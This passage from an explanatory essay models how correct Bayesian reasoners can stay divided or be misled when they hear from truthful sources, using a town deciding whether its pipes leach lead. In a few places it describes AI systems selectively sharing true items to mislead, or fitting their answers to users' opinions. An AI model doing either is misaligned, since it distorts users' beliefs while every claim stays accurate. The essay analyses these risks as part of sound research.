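| 20 | 71% | 99% | 27 points |
| 40 | 92% | 95% | 2 points |
| 60 | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| 100 | 99.7% | 67% | 33 points |

Early on, Omar reads 12 items out of 20 as a slightly unlucky run from a source that is right 80% of the time. By item 100, he can no longer believe in that much bad luck, and he stops trusting the items, even though nothing he has read counts against lead any more than it did at the start. A pollster who surveyed the two at item 40 would find them almost in agreement and might well forecast that they would stay that way.

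This result is partly reassuring for the town, since a vote held at item 40 would go well even though the long run goes badly. The smaller the doubt, the longer the agreement can last. But the result also means that "wait for more evidence" can be the wrong advice.

### What people fall back on when they are surprised

Even after finding that items are not right 80% of the time, Omar doesn't consider that they might be right 60% of the time. This is because, outside his narrow band, he gave every possible share of right items the same small weight in both states. Someone who expected 80% might more naturally give 70% a good deal of weight, 60% less, and 20% almost none.

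Acemoglu and colleagues show that the outcome then depends on how fast the weight falls in the tails of the distribution, far from the expected figure. A share of 60% is 20 points from what Omar expects if there is lead and 40 points from what he expects if there isn't. If his doubts follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, the 60% share multiplies his odds on lead by about 400 when the standard deviation is 10 points, and by about 26 billion when it is 5. With thin tails, shrinking the doubt makes the surprising share stronger evidence, and Nora and Omar end up agreeing.

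Thick tails fall away more slowly. If the weight falls with the square of the distance, a share twice as far away gets a quarter of the weight, however small the doubt becomes. Even endless evidence raises Omar's odds only from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%. The long-run gap in this case depends on how far apart the two expected figures are. If Nora expected 74% and Omar 76%, and both started at even odds, the gap would be less than a fifth of a percentage point.

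If a person's beliefs follow a bell curve but they are unsure how wide it should be, the resulting distribution has thick tails. Most people seem to be in this position with AI systems, whose error rates change with every release, though nobody has measured whether people's beliefs about chatbots have thick tails.

### Does evidence have an obvious direction?

An economist might object that it is absurd for Omar to give even a little weight, as he does under full support, to the idea that items pointing to lead are more common when the pipes are safe. On this view, people know which way a piece of evidence points, and more of it should never lower their confidence.

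Acemoglu and colleagues answer with two examples. A university president is deciding on a promotion in a field she doesn't know. The head of department tells her that journal A publishes only exceptional work, and the candidate has three papers in it. Two more would strengthen the candidate's case, but if there were 2,000, the president would start to doubt what she had been told about the journal. Likewise, nuclear residue at three sites looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building in the country suggests that the detector is responding to something else.

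The standard model can't represent this reaction. If a resident is certain that the share must be 60% or 40% and then sees 90%, she becomes sure there is lead even faster than if she had seen 60%. She attributes the excess to luck and keeps forecasting 60% for the next item, however long the share stays at 90%.

The two cases are convincing about extreme records, such as a truthful AI system finding against the same political party 2,000 times in a row, but less convincing about an ordinary mix like 60%. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address ordinary mixes. They proved that agreement can still fail when extra items pointing to lead never lower anyone's belief in lead, though failure is then no longer nearly certain.

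### Beliefs that come in bundles

Nora and Omar attach different meanings to the same share of items. Even people who agree completely about what each item would mean under each full description of the world can read evidence in opposite ways, if those descriptions cover more than one question.

When the only question is whether the pipes are lead or safe, two people who agree on how probable a report is under each answer also agree on its likelihood ratio, so the report moves them both in the same direction. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) describes a 2013 theorem by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff that extends this result to a question with any finite number of ordered answers. So if two careful reasoners move in opposite directions on the same report, they must disagree about something besides the pipes.

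The two sides often disagree about how reliable a source is. *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) gives the example of a barometer that reads the air pressure correctly 90% of the time if it works and incorrectly 90% of the time if it is faulty. Everyone agrees on these rates and sees the same readings. Someone who thinks the barometer has a 70% chance of working should treat a "low" reading as evidence of low pressure, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If they think the chance is only 30%, the ratio is about 0.5, and they should treat the same reading as evidence of high pressure.

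Freeborn simulated 40 people whose starting beliefs about the air pressure and the barometer's reliability were scattered evenly. After 20 pieces of evidence that the barometer read "low", they had split into two camps. One believed the pressure was low and the barometer was reliable, and the other believed the pressure was high and the barometer was unreliable. When the simulation added linked beliefs about the barometer's type and whether that type could be trusted, a larger group split into four camps. The camps formed without bias, private information or social pressure, because each person's beliefs about the barometer and the weather reinforced each other.

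Freeborn also proved a limit on this process. If people share the same links between beliefs and see the same evidence, they should expect their full sets of beliefs to move closer together on average, even if their views on separate questions spread out. Where those views do spread out, they should also become correlated.

Danenberg's example shows how correct updating can push people apart on every question at once. Two people are unsure whether the liberal or the conservative option is better on economic policy and on immigration policy. The first gives the liberal option a probability of 5/8 on each issue, and the second gives it 3/8. They then learn only that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative. The first person's probability for the liberal option rises to 3/4 on each issue, and the second person's falls to 1/4. If further evidence can never reveal more than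 this, their probabilities stay there.

Even so, the two don't diverge on everything, since each has doubled the probability that both right answers are conservative, the first from 1/8 to 1/4 and the second from 3/8 to 3/4. Danenberg ranks three kinds of polarization by how far Bayes' rule allows them. People can move apart on each separate issue and stay apart. They can also move apart on all joint claims of the form "at least this conservative on every issue" after a single report, but they can't stay apart that way in the long run. The strictest kind adds claims like "conservative on at least one issue", and correct updating never produces it, even temporarily.

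Every case of lasting disagreement here requires at least two states of the world that produce identical evidence. Without such a pair, Doob's theorem applies, and everyone who gives each state some weight converges to the truth. Freeborn also concedes that evidence sufficient to settle every belief should bring people together. So linked beliefs are a lasting obstacle to truthful AI only where its output leaves some important question open, such as whether to trust it.

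It is harder to say how much real polarization works like this. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, point to the 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans polled were unsure whom to believe, 32% believed Ford and 26% believed Kavanaugh. Days afterwards, only 22% were unsure, 45% believed Ford and 33% believed Kavanaugh, with about three-quarters of each party believing its own side's witness. Linked beliefs would produce this shift, but so would several days of partisan commentary, and polls of this kind don't track individuals over time. In a 2025 Pew survey that Danenberg cites, 67% of Americans said partisan disagreement over basic facts comes mainly from different interpretations of the same information, but this measures only what people think the cause is.

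A standard Bayesian can never expect her probability to move in a particular direction, because by her own lights it is a martingale, like the ratio in the merging proof. But people can often foresee which way their politics will drift if they join a certain group or move to a certain place. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that models of differing background beliefs and differing trust can't make this predictable polarization rational, and that anyone who defends it as rational has to give up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

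### A fact-checker that may be captured

In the barometer example, people's conclusions flip only if they think a bad instrument is reliably wrong. Few people think that of a fact-checker. More people suspect that it has an agenda and would say the same things whatever the facts were. Someone who suspects this won't treat a verdict as evidence for the opposite claim, but they won't learn from it either.

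Suppose an AI fact-checker issues verdicts on reports about a town's pipes. The pipes do leach lead, the checker is honest, and 60% of its verdicts point to lead. One listener thinks there is a 70% chance that companies hoping to replace the pipes have captured the checker. She believes a captured checker would produce that same 60% whether or not the pipes leached lead. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the checker is honest, in which case 40% of its verdicts would point to lead if the pipes were safe.

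If there is lead, captured and honest checkers are equally likely to produce the record she sees. If there is no lead, a captured checker is still just as likely to produce it, and only an honest one becomes less likely to. Write c for her probability of capture and L for the likelihood ratio the verdicts would have if she were sure the checker was honest. The verdicts then multiply her odds on lead by

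1 ÷ (c + (1 − c)/L)

As verdicts accumulate, L grows without limit and the second term shrinks toward zero, so the multiplier approaches 1/c. When c is 0.7, that limit is about 1.43. After 57 average verdicts, enough to take a trusting resident from even odds to 99%, the multiplier is 1.42, and a million more verdicts would add almost nothing. The listener ends at 59% if she starts at even odds and at 1.4% if she starts at 1%.

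Danenberg gives a general rule for such limits, which follows from Doob's theorem. In the long run, a person rules out every state of the world that doesn't fit the record and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The listener starts with four possibilities, and the verdicts rule out only safe pipes with an honest checker. If she started at even odds on lead, she is left with 15 parts for lead and an honest checker, 35 for lead and a captured checker, and 35 for safe pipes and a captured checker.

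By the same calculation, her probability that the checker is captured rises from 70% to 82%, even though the checker was honest and made no more mistakes than an honest checker should. For a listener who has the same initial suspicion but starts at 1% on lead, it rises to 99.6%, because she is almost sure the pipes are safe and a checker that keeps finding lead looks captured to her. A neighbour with the same suspicion who starts at 99% on lead sees the same verdicts and stays at about 70%.

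Even a small suspicion that the source is captured limits how confident a listener can become. If she starts at even odds and gives capture a 10% chance, she can never get past 91% confidence. To reach 99%, she must start with a suspicion of about 1% or less. Because the suspicion is about the source, it applies to everything the source produces. Ten thousand conversations with one AI model are evidence from one possibly captured source, so someone making the long-run exposure argument can't count them as ten thousand separate reasons to believe.

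The limit holds only because the listener expects a captured checker to look exactly like an honest one reporting real lead. If she had expected a captured checker to find lead 90% of the time, a steady rate of 60% would have shown her that the checker was honest, and she would have learned the truth about the pipes. Evidence can refute a suspicion that implies a definite prediction, but not one that people adjust afterward to fit whatever the checker does. Anyone who adjusts a suspicion that way has stopped applying Bayes' rule.

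### How a rival can create the suspicion

A persuader who wants the town to think its water is safe can attack the checker instead of arguing about the water. He can say that the checker belongs to the pipe companies and would report lead whether or not it was there. Suppose a listener starts at even odds that the water contains lead. If the persuader raises her suspicion of the checker from 5% to 70%, the highest confidence she can reach from endless reports of lead falls from 95% to 59%.

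Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear outside voices, from echo chambers, where people may hear them all the time but have learned in advance to distrust them. Exposure to outside voices can burst a bubble, but it can also make an echo chamber stronger. Nguyen adds that studies showing that most people see media from across the political spectrum are evidence only against bubbles. The long-run argument relies on exposure, which is in effect a remedy for bubbles.

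Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer named Edgar Welch went there with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of his online forum decided that he was a paid actor and counted his report as further proof of the conspiracy.

Endre Begby, a philosopher at Simon Fraser University, calls one version of this technique, which has the form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p", evidential preemption. In 2015, for example, the broadcaster Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, and then gave his own explanation. Begby argues that listeners who have good reason to trust such a speaker also have reason to trust the speaker's view of the evidence as a whole, including the part they haven't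 heard yet, so they can reasonably discount that part when they hear it. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, a later paper by Begby, argues that echo chambers can exist without any of their members being irrational.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning itself gives listeners no reason to discount opposing testimony. If a stranger in the street says it is 2 PM and warns that others may say 4 PM, a sensible listener trusts her less than if she had left out the warning. When a law professor predicts disagreement about a court ruling, a listener can have good reason to believe her over a pundit, but that reason comes from what the listener already knows about the professor. Disagreement from an equally eminent professor would still count as evidence.

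Butzer seems right about this, and the captured-checker calculation supports him, since a warning can lower the limit only if the listener finds the person giving it credible. The rival also shouldn't gain much when the checker reports lead as the rival predicted. Everyone expected that report, so it hardly distinguishes an honest rival from a dishonest one. But Butzer criticises only preemption that acknowledges an opposing view and sets it aside, not preemption that attacks the source, which Begby also describes. Attacking the source would do the most damage to a truthful AI system, because the system's maker, funding and training give a rival plenty to criticise, and some of the criticism would be true.

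Distrust is sometimes justified. Nguyen observes that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have done well to believe that most people around him were corrupt and out to mislead him. Someone inside such a structure of trust can't easily tell whether her distrust is justified.

### Which checks help

The listener needs evidence whose pattern would depend on whether there is lead, even if the checker were captured. More verdicts from the same checker can't provide that.

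The simplest such evidence is a test she runs herself. If a home kit is right nine times in ten, whether or not the water contains lead, one positive result multiplies her odds that it does by 9, far more than any number of verdicts can. An admission from someone with the opposite interest works the same way. If a water company that would have to pay for new pipes announces that it has found lead, capture by the pipe companies doesn't explain the announcement.

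Other checkers help if the listener thinks that each one's honesty is independent of the others'. If she gives each a separate 70% chance of being captured, each can multiply her odds by up to 1.43, and 13 of them could take her from even odds to 99%. If she thinks they are all honest or all captured together, the 13 count for no more than one. According to Nguyen, echo chambers exploit this, for example by treating many separate climate scientists as mouthpieces for a single source. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence*, by Young, Madsen and de-Wit, provides some experimental support for the mechanism. In its preregistered experiment, people's beliefs could polarize after conflicting testimony when they differed over whether the sources were independent. This is a practical concern for AI because several chatbots may share training data or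 run on one company's model under different names, so a suspicious listener would be right to ask whether they are independent.

The listener can also test the checker directly by giving it cases from towns where everyone already accepts that the pipes are safe and counting how often it reports lead. She assumes an honest checker would do this in 40% of cases and a captured one in 60%. If the checker reports lead at the honest rate, about 67 cases would raise her probability that it is honest from 30% to 99%. Its verdicts on her own town could then move her from even odds to about 99%.

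Each of these remedies requires her to trust something else, such as the maker of the kit or whoever established that the other towns' pipes were safe. Nguyen argues that nearly all so-called neutral evidence depends on long chains of trust, so evidence alone can't persuade someone who has learned to distrust every link. Most people don't have that level of distrust about water pipes, so the remedies can work for them, as long as the checker's owner can't choose the test cases.

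## Check which evidence reaches people and whether they know how it was selected

An owner who chooses a checker's test cases can make a bad checker look good without misreporting any of them. Anyone who passes on news can do something similar through selective sharing, which means passing on only the true items that support one side. In the town example, 40% of honest items point to safe water even though the pipes leach lead, so a persuader who wants residents to think the water is safe can keep sending them accurate reports. A truthful AI system can do this too, because every item it shares is true.

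Selective sharing can make a resident certain that the water is safe. It can also leave her initial belief unchanged, or slow her learning so much that the town votes years before she learns the truth. The outcome depends on how well she understands the selection and how many items the persuader can choose from.

### Friends who share only one side

*Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2022) models people who get some of their news from friends. They want to answer a question with two possible answers, such as whether water contains lead or is safe. In each round, each person receives a first-hand item of news with probability γ, the arrival rate. The item points to the right answer with probability q, the information quality, which is 0.6 in the town. Anyone who receives an item then either forwards it to friends or stays silent. Items are verifiable, so nobody can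 invent or alter one, much as people can forward a newspaper article but can't edit it.

Normal friends forward every item they receive, while dogmatic friends forward only items that support one answer. Everyone knows which friends are dogmatic and which answer each one favours. But listeners can't tell whether a silent dogmatic friend received nothing that week or withheld an item that didn't support his answer.

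The first result in the paper, Remark 1, supports the optimist. A listener who knows the arrival rate exactly will learn the truth in the long run, whatever mix of friends she has. Suppose a resident's uncle receives an item in 95% of weeks but forwards only reports that the water is safe. He forwards something in 38% of weeks if the pipes leach lead and in 57% if they are safe. Each report he forwards is evidence against lead, but each silent week is evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.43, or about 1.44. The pipes do leach lead, so his reports and silences together raise her log-odds of lead by an average of 0.073 a week. A friend who forwarded everything would raise them by 0.077, so the uncle's attempt to mislead her barely slows her learning.

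### When listeners misread the silences

Bowen and colleagues then suppose that listeners underestimate how often their friends receive news, and so attribute too many silences to a lack of news. This is one way to model selection neglect, which means interpreting shared items without allowing enough for those held back. Apart from this mistake, the listeners apply Bayes' rule correctly.

The table applies the model to the uncle using made-up numbers. He still receives an item in 95% of weeks, and only his niece's estimate of that figure changes.

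| How often she thinks he receives an item | His average weekly effect on her log-odds of lead | Unselected sources that truth needs to outweigh him |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (correct) | +0.073 | none |
| 85.5% | +0.033 | none |
| 76% | about 0 | none |
| 50% | −0.071 | more than 0.9 |
| Close to 0% | −0.154 | more than 2 |

A small misjudgement does little harm here, because what she learns from the uncle's silences still outweighs the misleading effect of his reports. If the items were of lower quality, the same misjudgement could mislead her. Proposition 3 in the paper shows that there is a quality threshold between 0.5 and 1 for any listener who underestimates the arrival rate, however slightly, and has more dogmatic friends on one side than on the other. Below the threshold, she becomes certain of whatever most of her dogmatic friends favour, whether or not it is true. Above it, she learns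 the truth. Proposition 4 shows that the threshold rises as her dogmatic friends become more unevenly split or her misjudgement grows, and falls as she gains normal friends.

If her dogmatic friends are evenly balanced, she eventually learns the truth at any quality above 0.5. They can still mislead her for a while, because after one round a neglectful listener's average belief moves further toward whichever answer was more likely at the start. That effect disappears as items accumulate, but the effect of having more dogmatic friends on one side persists.

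The threshold is easiest to work out for near-total neglect, where the listener takes the items she receives at face value and learns nothing from silence. Suppose she has d dogmatic friends, all on the false side, and u unselected sources, which are her normal friends plus her own first-hand items. If every source receives one item a round, the unselected sources bring her qu items for the truth and (1 − q)u against it, a net gain of (2q − 1)u. Her dogmatic friends bring (1 − q)d items against it. Error therefore wins when

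(1 − q) · d > (2q − 1) · u

At the town's quality of 0.6, this becomes 0.4d > 0.2u, so the truth prevails only with more than two unselected sources for every dogmatic friend. At a quality of 0.9, error would prevail only with more than eight dogmatic friends for every unselected source.

In an average week, a resident with two dogmatic friends and two unselected sources receives 1.2 items that point to lead and 1.6 that point to safe water. If she starts at even odds, after about 28 weeks she is 99% sure that the water is safe. Everything she has read is accurate, and reading more of the same will make her more certain.

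### Why Bayes' rule doesn't rescue her

This resident's model is misspecified, meaning that it rules out the way the evidence actually arises. She gives the real arrival rate a probability of zero, so the convergence theorems guarantee nothing about her beliefs.

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that such a learner's beliefs settle on the possibility, among those she allows, that is closest to the real process. Closest here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood a hypothesis loses compared with the truth. In the example, 43% of the items that reach her point to lead. She thinks the figure must be 60% if there is lead and 40% if there isn't, and 43% fits the second figure much better.

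Wrong beliefs about familiar sources can also spread to new ones. Hu, Kovach and Li (2023), in *Learning News Bias*, studied a voter who is certain of the wrong figure for the slant of the outlets he knows, and who uses those outlets as yardsticks. He might think, for instance, that Fox News is more neutral than it is and that CNN is more liberal than it is. In the long run, he misjudges the slant of every unfamiliar source by the same amount:

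Δ = the sum, over the familiar sources he misjudges, of relative precision × error about that source's slant

A source's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its random errors. Its relative precision is its precision divided by the sum of 1 and the total precision of all the sources he misjudges. If he misjudges only one outlet, by two points, and its precision is 1, then its relative precision is 1/2 and Δ is one point. A neutral chatbot would then look one point too liberal to him, however long he used it. No new source, however accurate, would reduce this error, because Δ depends only on the sources he misjudged at the start.

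### Whether people neglect selection

An obvious objection to the model of the uncle is that the niece could find her mistake by counting. She thinks he almost never receives news, but he forwards something in 38% of weeks. Bowen and colleagues concede that their results may not hold if listeners can learn the true arrival rate. They respond that people in experiments keep neglecting selection even when they have ample opportunity to stop.

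*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) provides the best example. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An information source then revealed all the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess, adding numbers that disagreed only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants were told this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. Someone who had guessed "above" could work out that the expected value of each hidden number was 70.

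In one task, most participants saw four numbers, 130, 130, 150 and 70, which average 120. Two more numbers were hidden, and allowing for them lowers the correct estimate to about 103. A control group, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave a median answer of 103. The participants who had to infer the hidden numbers gave a median of 110.

Across all the tasks, the two groups differed on average by 40% to 60% of what complete neglect would produce, but many participants either corrected for the selection fully or ignored it. Of the 224 people in the main version and two variants, 51 (23%) neglected the hidden numbers completely or almost completely. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't reduce the neglect. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut it by about half, so many people had probably not thought of those numbers at all.

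Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found something similar in a game where one player could disclose or withhold information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback. The two experiments give different impressions of how much feedback helps, but residents rarely get any, because nobody tells them later which reports an uncle or a chatbot withheld.

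We know less about how much people neglect selection outside the laboratory. A niece who has known her uncle for years may discount what he tells her more heavily than participants discounted what a computer showed them. On the other hand, Enke's participants knew the exact selection rule, and users of a news feed or chatbot usually don't. If the split in the experiment carries over, some residents belong in the first row of the uncle's table and others in the last, and the same uncle will move their beliefs in opposite directions.

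### The climate example

Bowen and colleagues apply their model to American opinion on climate change. In 1997, 46% of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2021, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said so.

The simulation has 10,000 members of each party, who all receive first-hand information of the same quality. Each member has four normal friends, six dogmatic friends who take their party's side and four dogmatic friends who take the other side, and each underestimates the arrival rate by a tenth. Halfway through, everyone's number of friends quadruples, to imitate the rise of social media around 2011. Anyone whose belief is above 50% counts as agreeing that the effects have begun. At the end, about 80% of the Democrats and 40% of the Republicans agree.

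The simulation appears to match the trend well, but the simulated information is extremely poor. The paper's formula gives a quality threshold of about 50.6% for these small circles and this small misjudgement, and the simulated items point the right way only about 50.4% of the time, so one item would move a person from even odds to 50.4%. Even near-total neglect would raise the threshold only to 55%. Bowen and colleagues suggest that well-funded campaigns to spread doubt lowered the quality of climate information. That is plausible, but it is hard to believe that a typical report was barely better than a coin toss. They also chose the circle size and item quality to fit the trend, and they acknowledge that other forces were probably at work. Selective sharing may well have contributed to the split between the parties, but this simulation is weak evidence that it was the main cause.

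### More friends, better items and too much suspicion

Having more friends can make the effect of selective sharing worse. A resident who takes items at face value and has one dogmatic friend and one normal friend has two unselected sources, the normal friend and her own items. At a quality of 0.6, this puts her exactly on the borderline between truth and error. If she gains another friend of each kind, she has three unselected sources against two dogmatic friends, and she ends up in error. Bowen and colleagues proved that the quality threshold always rises when the number of friends of every kind grows in the same proportion, because a person's own first-hand information then makes up a smaller share of what she hears.

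Better items are a more reliable remedy. A resident with one dogmatic friend and no source but her own items needs a quality above 2/3 to learn the truth, so at 0.6 she ends up believing that the water is safe. If a news aggregator replaced every five items with a digest that reported only which answer most of them supported, the digest would discard information but be right about 68% of the time, which is just enough for her to learn the truth. Her dogmatic friend would have to receive digests too, since he could otherwise keep forwarding single reports. An AI system that summarised the town's reports fairly could produce these digests. But a modest improvement in quality can divide a town more sharply if it lifts some residents over their thresholds and leaves most of the others below.

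A listener can also be too suspicious. If she overestimates how often evidence arrives, she treats ordinary silence as concealment, and her beliefs can move away from whatever her dogmatic friends favour. The same could happen with a truthful AI system that shares only evidence for the truth. Suppose a town's water contains lead and a chatbot passes on only the reports of lead. It receives a report of some kind in half of all weeks, but a resident thinks it receives one in 95% of them. On average, the chatbot then lowers her log-odds of lead by about 0.135 a week. It would have done better to pass on the reports of safe water as well.

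### Propagandists who share only real studies

Individual studies of a difficult question often point to the wrong answer, which gives anyone who wants to share evidence selectively plenty to choose from. The tobacco industry took advantage of this in 1954, when a research committee it had set up sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a model to test whether this method could work even if nobody faked or suppressed a result.

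Scientists in the model compare a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. They test whichever treatment they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule. Policy makers do no research themselves. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and learn from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who reads all the scientists' results and passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse.

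In many of the simulations, all the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. On average, a policy maker's belief in the truth changes each round like this:

next belief = Y_P × Y_S × present belief

The scientists' influence, Y_S, is always above 1, and the propagandist's, Y_P, is always below 1. If their product is below 1, policy makers get further from the truth every round, so a longer scientific debate does more harm.

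The policy makers apply Bayes' rule, but they treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. In the friends model's terms, this is near-total neglect. The tug of war has the same logic as the inequality between dogmatic friends and unselected sources. In the main version, policy makers also count a study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist lost some influence, but the pattern stayed broadly the same.

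Small studies are more likely to mislead. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, a study of ten patients has about a 26% chance of producing fewer than five successes and so favouring the old one. The chance that fewer than half the patients succeed falls to about 13% with 100 patients and below 0.1% with 1,000. A field that runs many small studies therefore gives a propagandist many misleading results to choose from. Adding more scientists can also make things worse if policy makers keep listening to the same number of them, because the propagandist has more misleading results to share and the policy makers hear no more of the other results.

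A propagandist with a research budget can also run studies and publish only the favourable ones. This works best when each study is as small as possible. With a budget for 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 single-patient studies and publish the 450 or so in which the new treatment failed. But when the field is large and the question is hard, passing on other people's results often works better, and is cheaper and less risky.

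Weatherall and colleagues think their model and the historical record together make it likely that the strategy delayed action on smoking, though they accept that a model alone can't show this. The more important point for truthful AI is that checking every claim for accuracy would not have stopped the propagandist, because all the claims were accurate.

### Balance that teaches nothing

People who don't want to mislead can also select evidence badly. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers, who now got all their news from the journalist, still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had reported two results at random. Fair reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than random reporting did. They moved toward the truth only because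 the results favouring the better treatment were stronger on average.

The town's items are cruder and all have the same strength. If every week a reporter presents one item that points to lead and one that points to safe water, the two cancel out, and a resident who starts at 1% stays at 1% forever. She is right not to update. In a town with plenty of reports, the reporter could find one for each side whether or not the pipes leached lead, so the pair carries no information.

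This outcome differs from being misled and calls for a different remedy. A reminder that some items are missing may help a resident who has become certain of a falsehood by overlooking them. It doesn't help the reader of balanced pairs, who needs to know how many reports there were on each side.

### Learning that takes too long

By Remark 1, a fully aware listener will learn the truth, but the uncle had at most one item a week to choose from. A persuader with more items to choose from is much harder to learn from, even for someone who understands exactly what he is doing.

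Suppose a persuader sees a new pool of items about the pipes each week. He shows residents one item that points to safe water if the pool contains any, and otherwise shows them nothing. As before, 40% of items point to safe water, and 60% would if the pipes were safe. Residents know his method and the size of his pool, start at even odds on whether the pipes are safe, and have no other source of information.

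With a pool of ten, the chance that he has nothing to show in a given week is 0.6¹⁰ if the pipes leach lead, which is about 0.6%, or one week in 165. If the pipes are safe, the chance is 0.4¹⁰, about 0.01%. A week in which he shows nothing multiplies the odds on lead by about 58, and every other week lowers them by about 0.6%. The table gives the time at which the average log-odds correspond to 99%, again with invented numbers.

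| Items in the pool | Share of weeks with nothing to show | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57 weeks |
| 3 | 22% | 37 weeks |
| 10 | 0.6% | 247 weeks, or nearly 5 years |
| 20 | 0.004% | 17,700 weeks, or 340 years |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 1.9 million weeks, or 36,000 years |

A pool of one item takes the same 57 weeks as the original example, because residents can always tell what the item was. A pool of three is quicker, because a week in which none of the three items supports the persuader is strong evidence and still happens fairly often. With larger pools, the time rises steeply.

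These averages make the larger pools look better than they are. With a pool of ten, about 22% of residents would have seen no silent week after 250 weeks, and those residents would put the probability of lead at only 18%. With a pool of 30, half of the residents would have seen no silent week even after 3.1 million weeks.

The vote is in 13 weeks. With a pool of ten, about 92% of residents would have seen no silence by then, and their estimate of the chance that the water contains lead would have fallen from 50% to 48%. That estimate would be reasonable given what they had seen, but it would leave most of the town slightly favoring the wrong answer. Residents who took the persuader's reports at face value would be far more mistaken, because 12 reports are enough to make them 99% sure that the water is safe.

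*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more general version in which a sender sees N pieces of evidence and can show up to K of them. The sender's best strategy is to show the K most favourable. As N grows with K fixed, the link between the truth and the receiver's response may strengthen at first but eventually falls to zero, even though the receiver knows N and K and correctly allows for the selection.

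Farina and colleagues then tested the theory with people, with K set to 1 or 3 and N set to K, 10 or 50. Senders showed more favourable evidence as N grew. Receivers rightly became more sceptical, but not sceptical enough. They were told how large N was, but the researchers note that in many real settings only the sender knows. A resident can't easily guess how many documents a chatbot searched before it picked one, and the number could be far larger than 30.

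A minority of senders in the experiment behaved better than the theory predicted. They showed their best evidence when the truth favored them but held it back when it would have misled the receiver, which made messages more informative on average. An AI persuader would do the same only if its developers built it to. This behavior would come close to the "broad" notion of truthfulness, which forbids using true statements to mislead.

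Farina and colleagues say that requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of items would have little effect, because senders with a large pool already show as many as they can. Bans on selection would be hard to enforce, since outsiders can't easily detect it.

The long waits in the table depend on the persuader being the only source. An aware resident who also receives one unselected item a week becomes 99% sure of the truth in about 57 weeks, as in the original example, and a persuader with a pool of 30 makes almost no difference to her. For a resident who takes everything at face value, the persuader's weekly report outweighs the unselected item by five to one, and after about 14 weeks she is 99% sure that the water is safe. To learn the truth, she would need more than five unselected items for each of the persuader's reports.

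## Check whether people's beliefs decide what evidence they see next

In the calculations so far, a resident's beliefs did not affect which items they received. The uncle forwarded the same reports whether or not his niece agreed with him. In practice, beliefs affect which sources people consult, whom they trust and what they ask a chatbot, and the chatbot may fit its answer to the opinion in the question, so a mistaken belief can cut off or distort the evidence that would have corrected it.

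### People who stop looking

Economists have studied the simplest case since 1974, when Michael Rothschild analysed a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Each price the seller tries brings in both revenue and information. This is a two-armed bandit problem, named after a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different rates. A player learns about a lever only by pulling it, and each pull uses a turn that could have gone to the other lever. Rothschild found that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth about demand. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) explains that experimenting is costly, so the best policy may give it up too early to find the truth. A seller who then settles on the wrong price never sees the sales that would have revealed the mistake.

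*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example with two possible demand curves. At price p, the chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds, and wants to maximize expected revenue from the next customer, will charge exactly 1. Whether or not the customer buys, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the seller's belief stays at two-thirds forever. The best price would bring in about 7% more revenue if the second curve is right and 9% more if the first is. The paper also shows that if the seller always avoids prices at which the two curves nearly agree, beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast.

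The same thing can happen to a resident who reads about the pipes. Suppose she starts at even odds, receives the original unselected items, and stops reading once she is about 92% sure that the water is safe, which takes six more items for "safe" than for "lead". The pipes actually leach lead, but about 9 in 100 such residents will reach that point and stop. If they had kept reading, they would have learned the truth with probability one. Stopping is reasonable, since checking takes time and 92% is enough for many purposes.

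Sharing what people find doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) considers a series of people who each make a fixed number of choices and pass on the full record to the next person. It reports that failure to learn is typical, in the sense that it has a positive probability in essentially every version of this setup, even though each person has the chance to experiment.

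### Trust that depends on agreement

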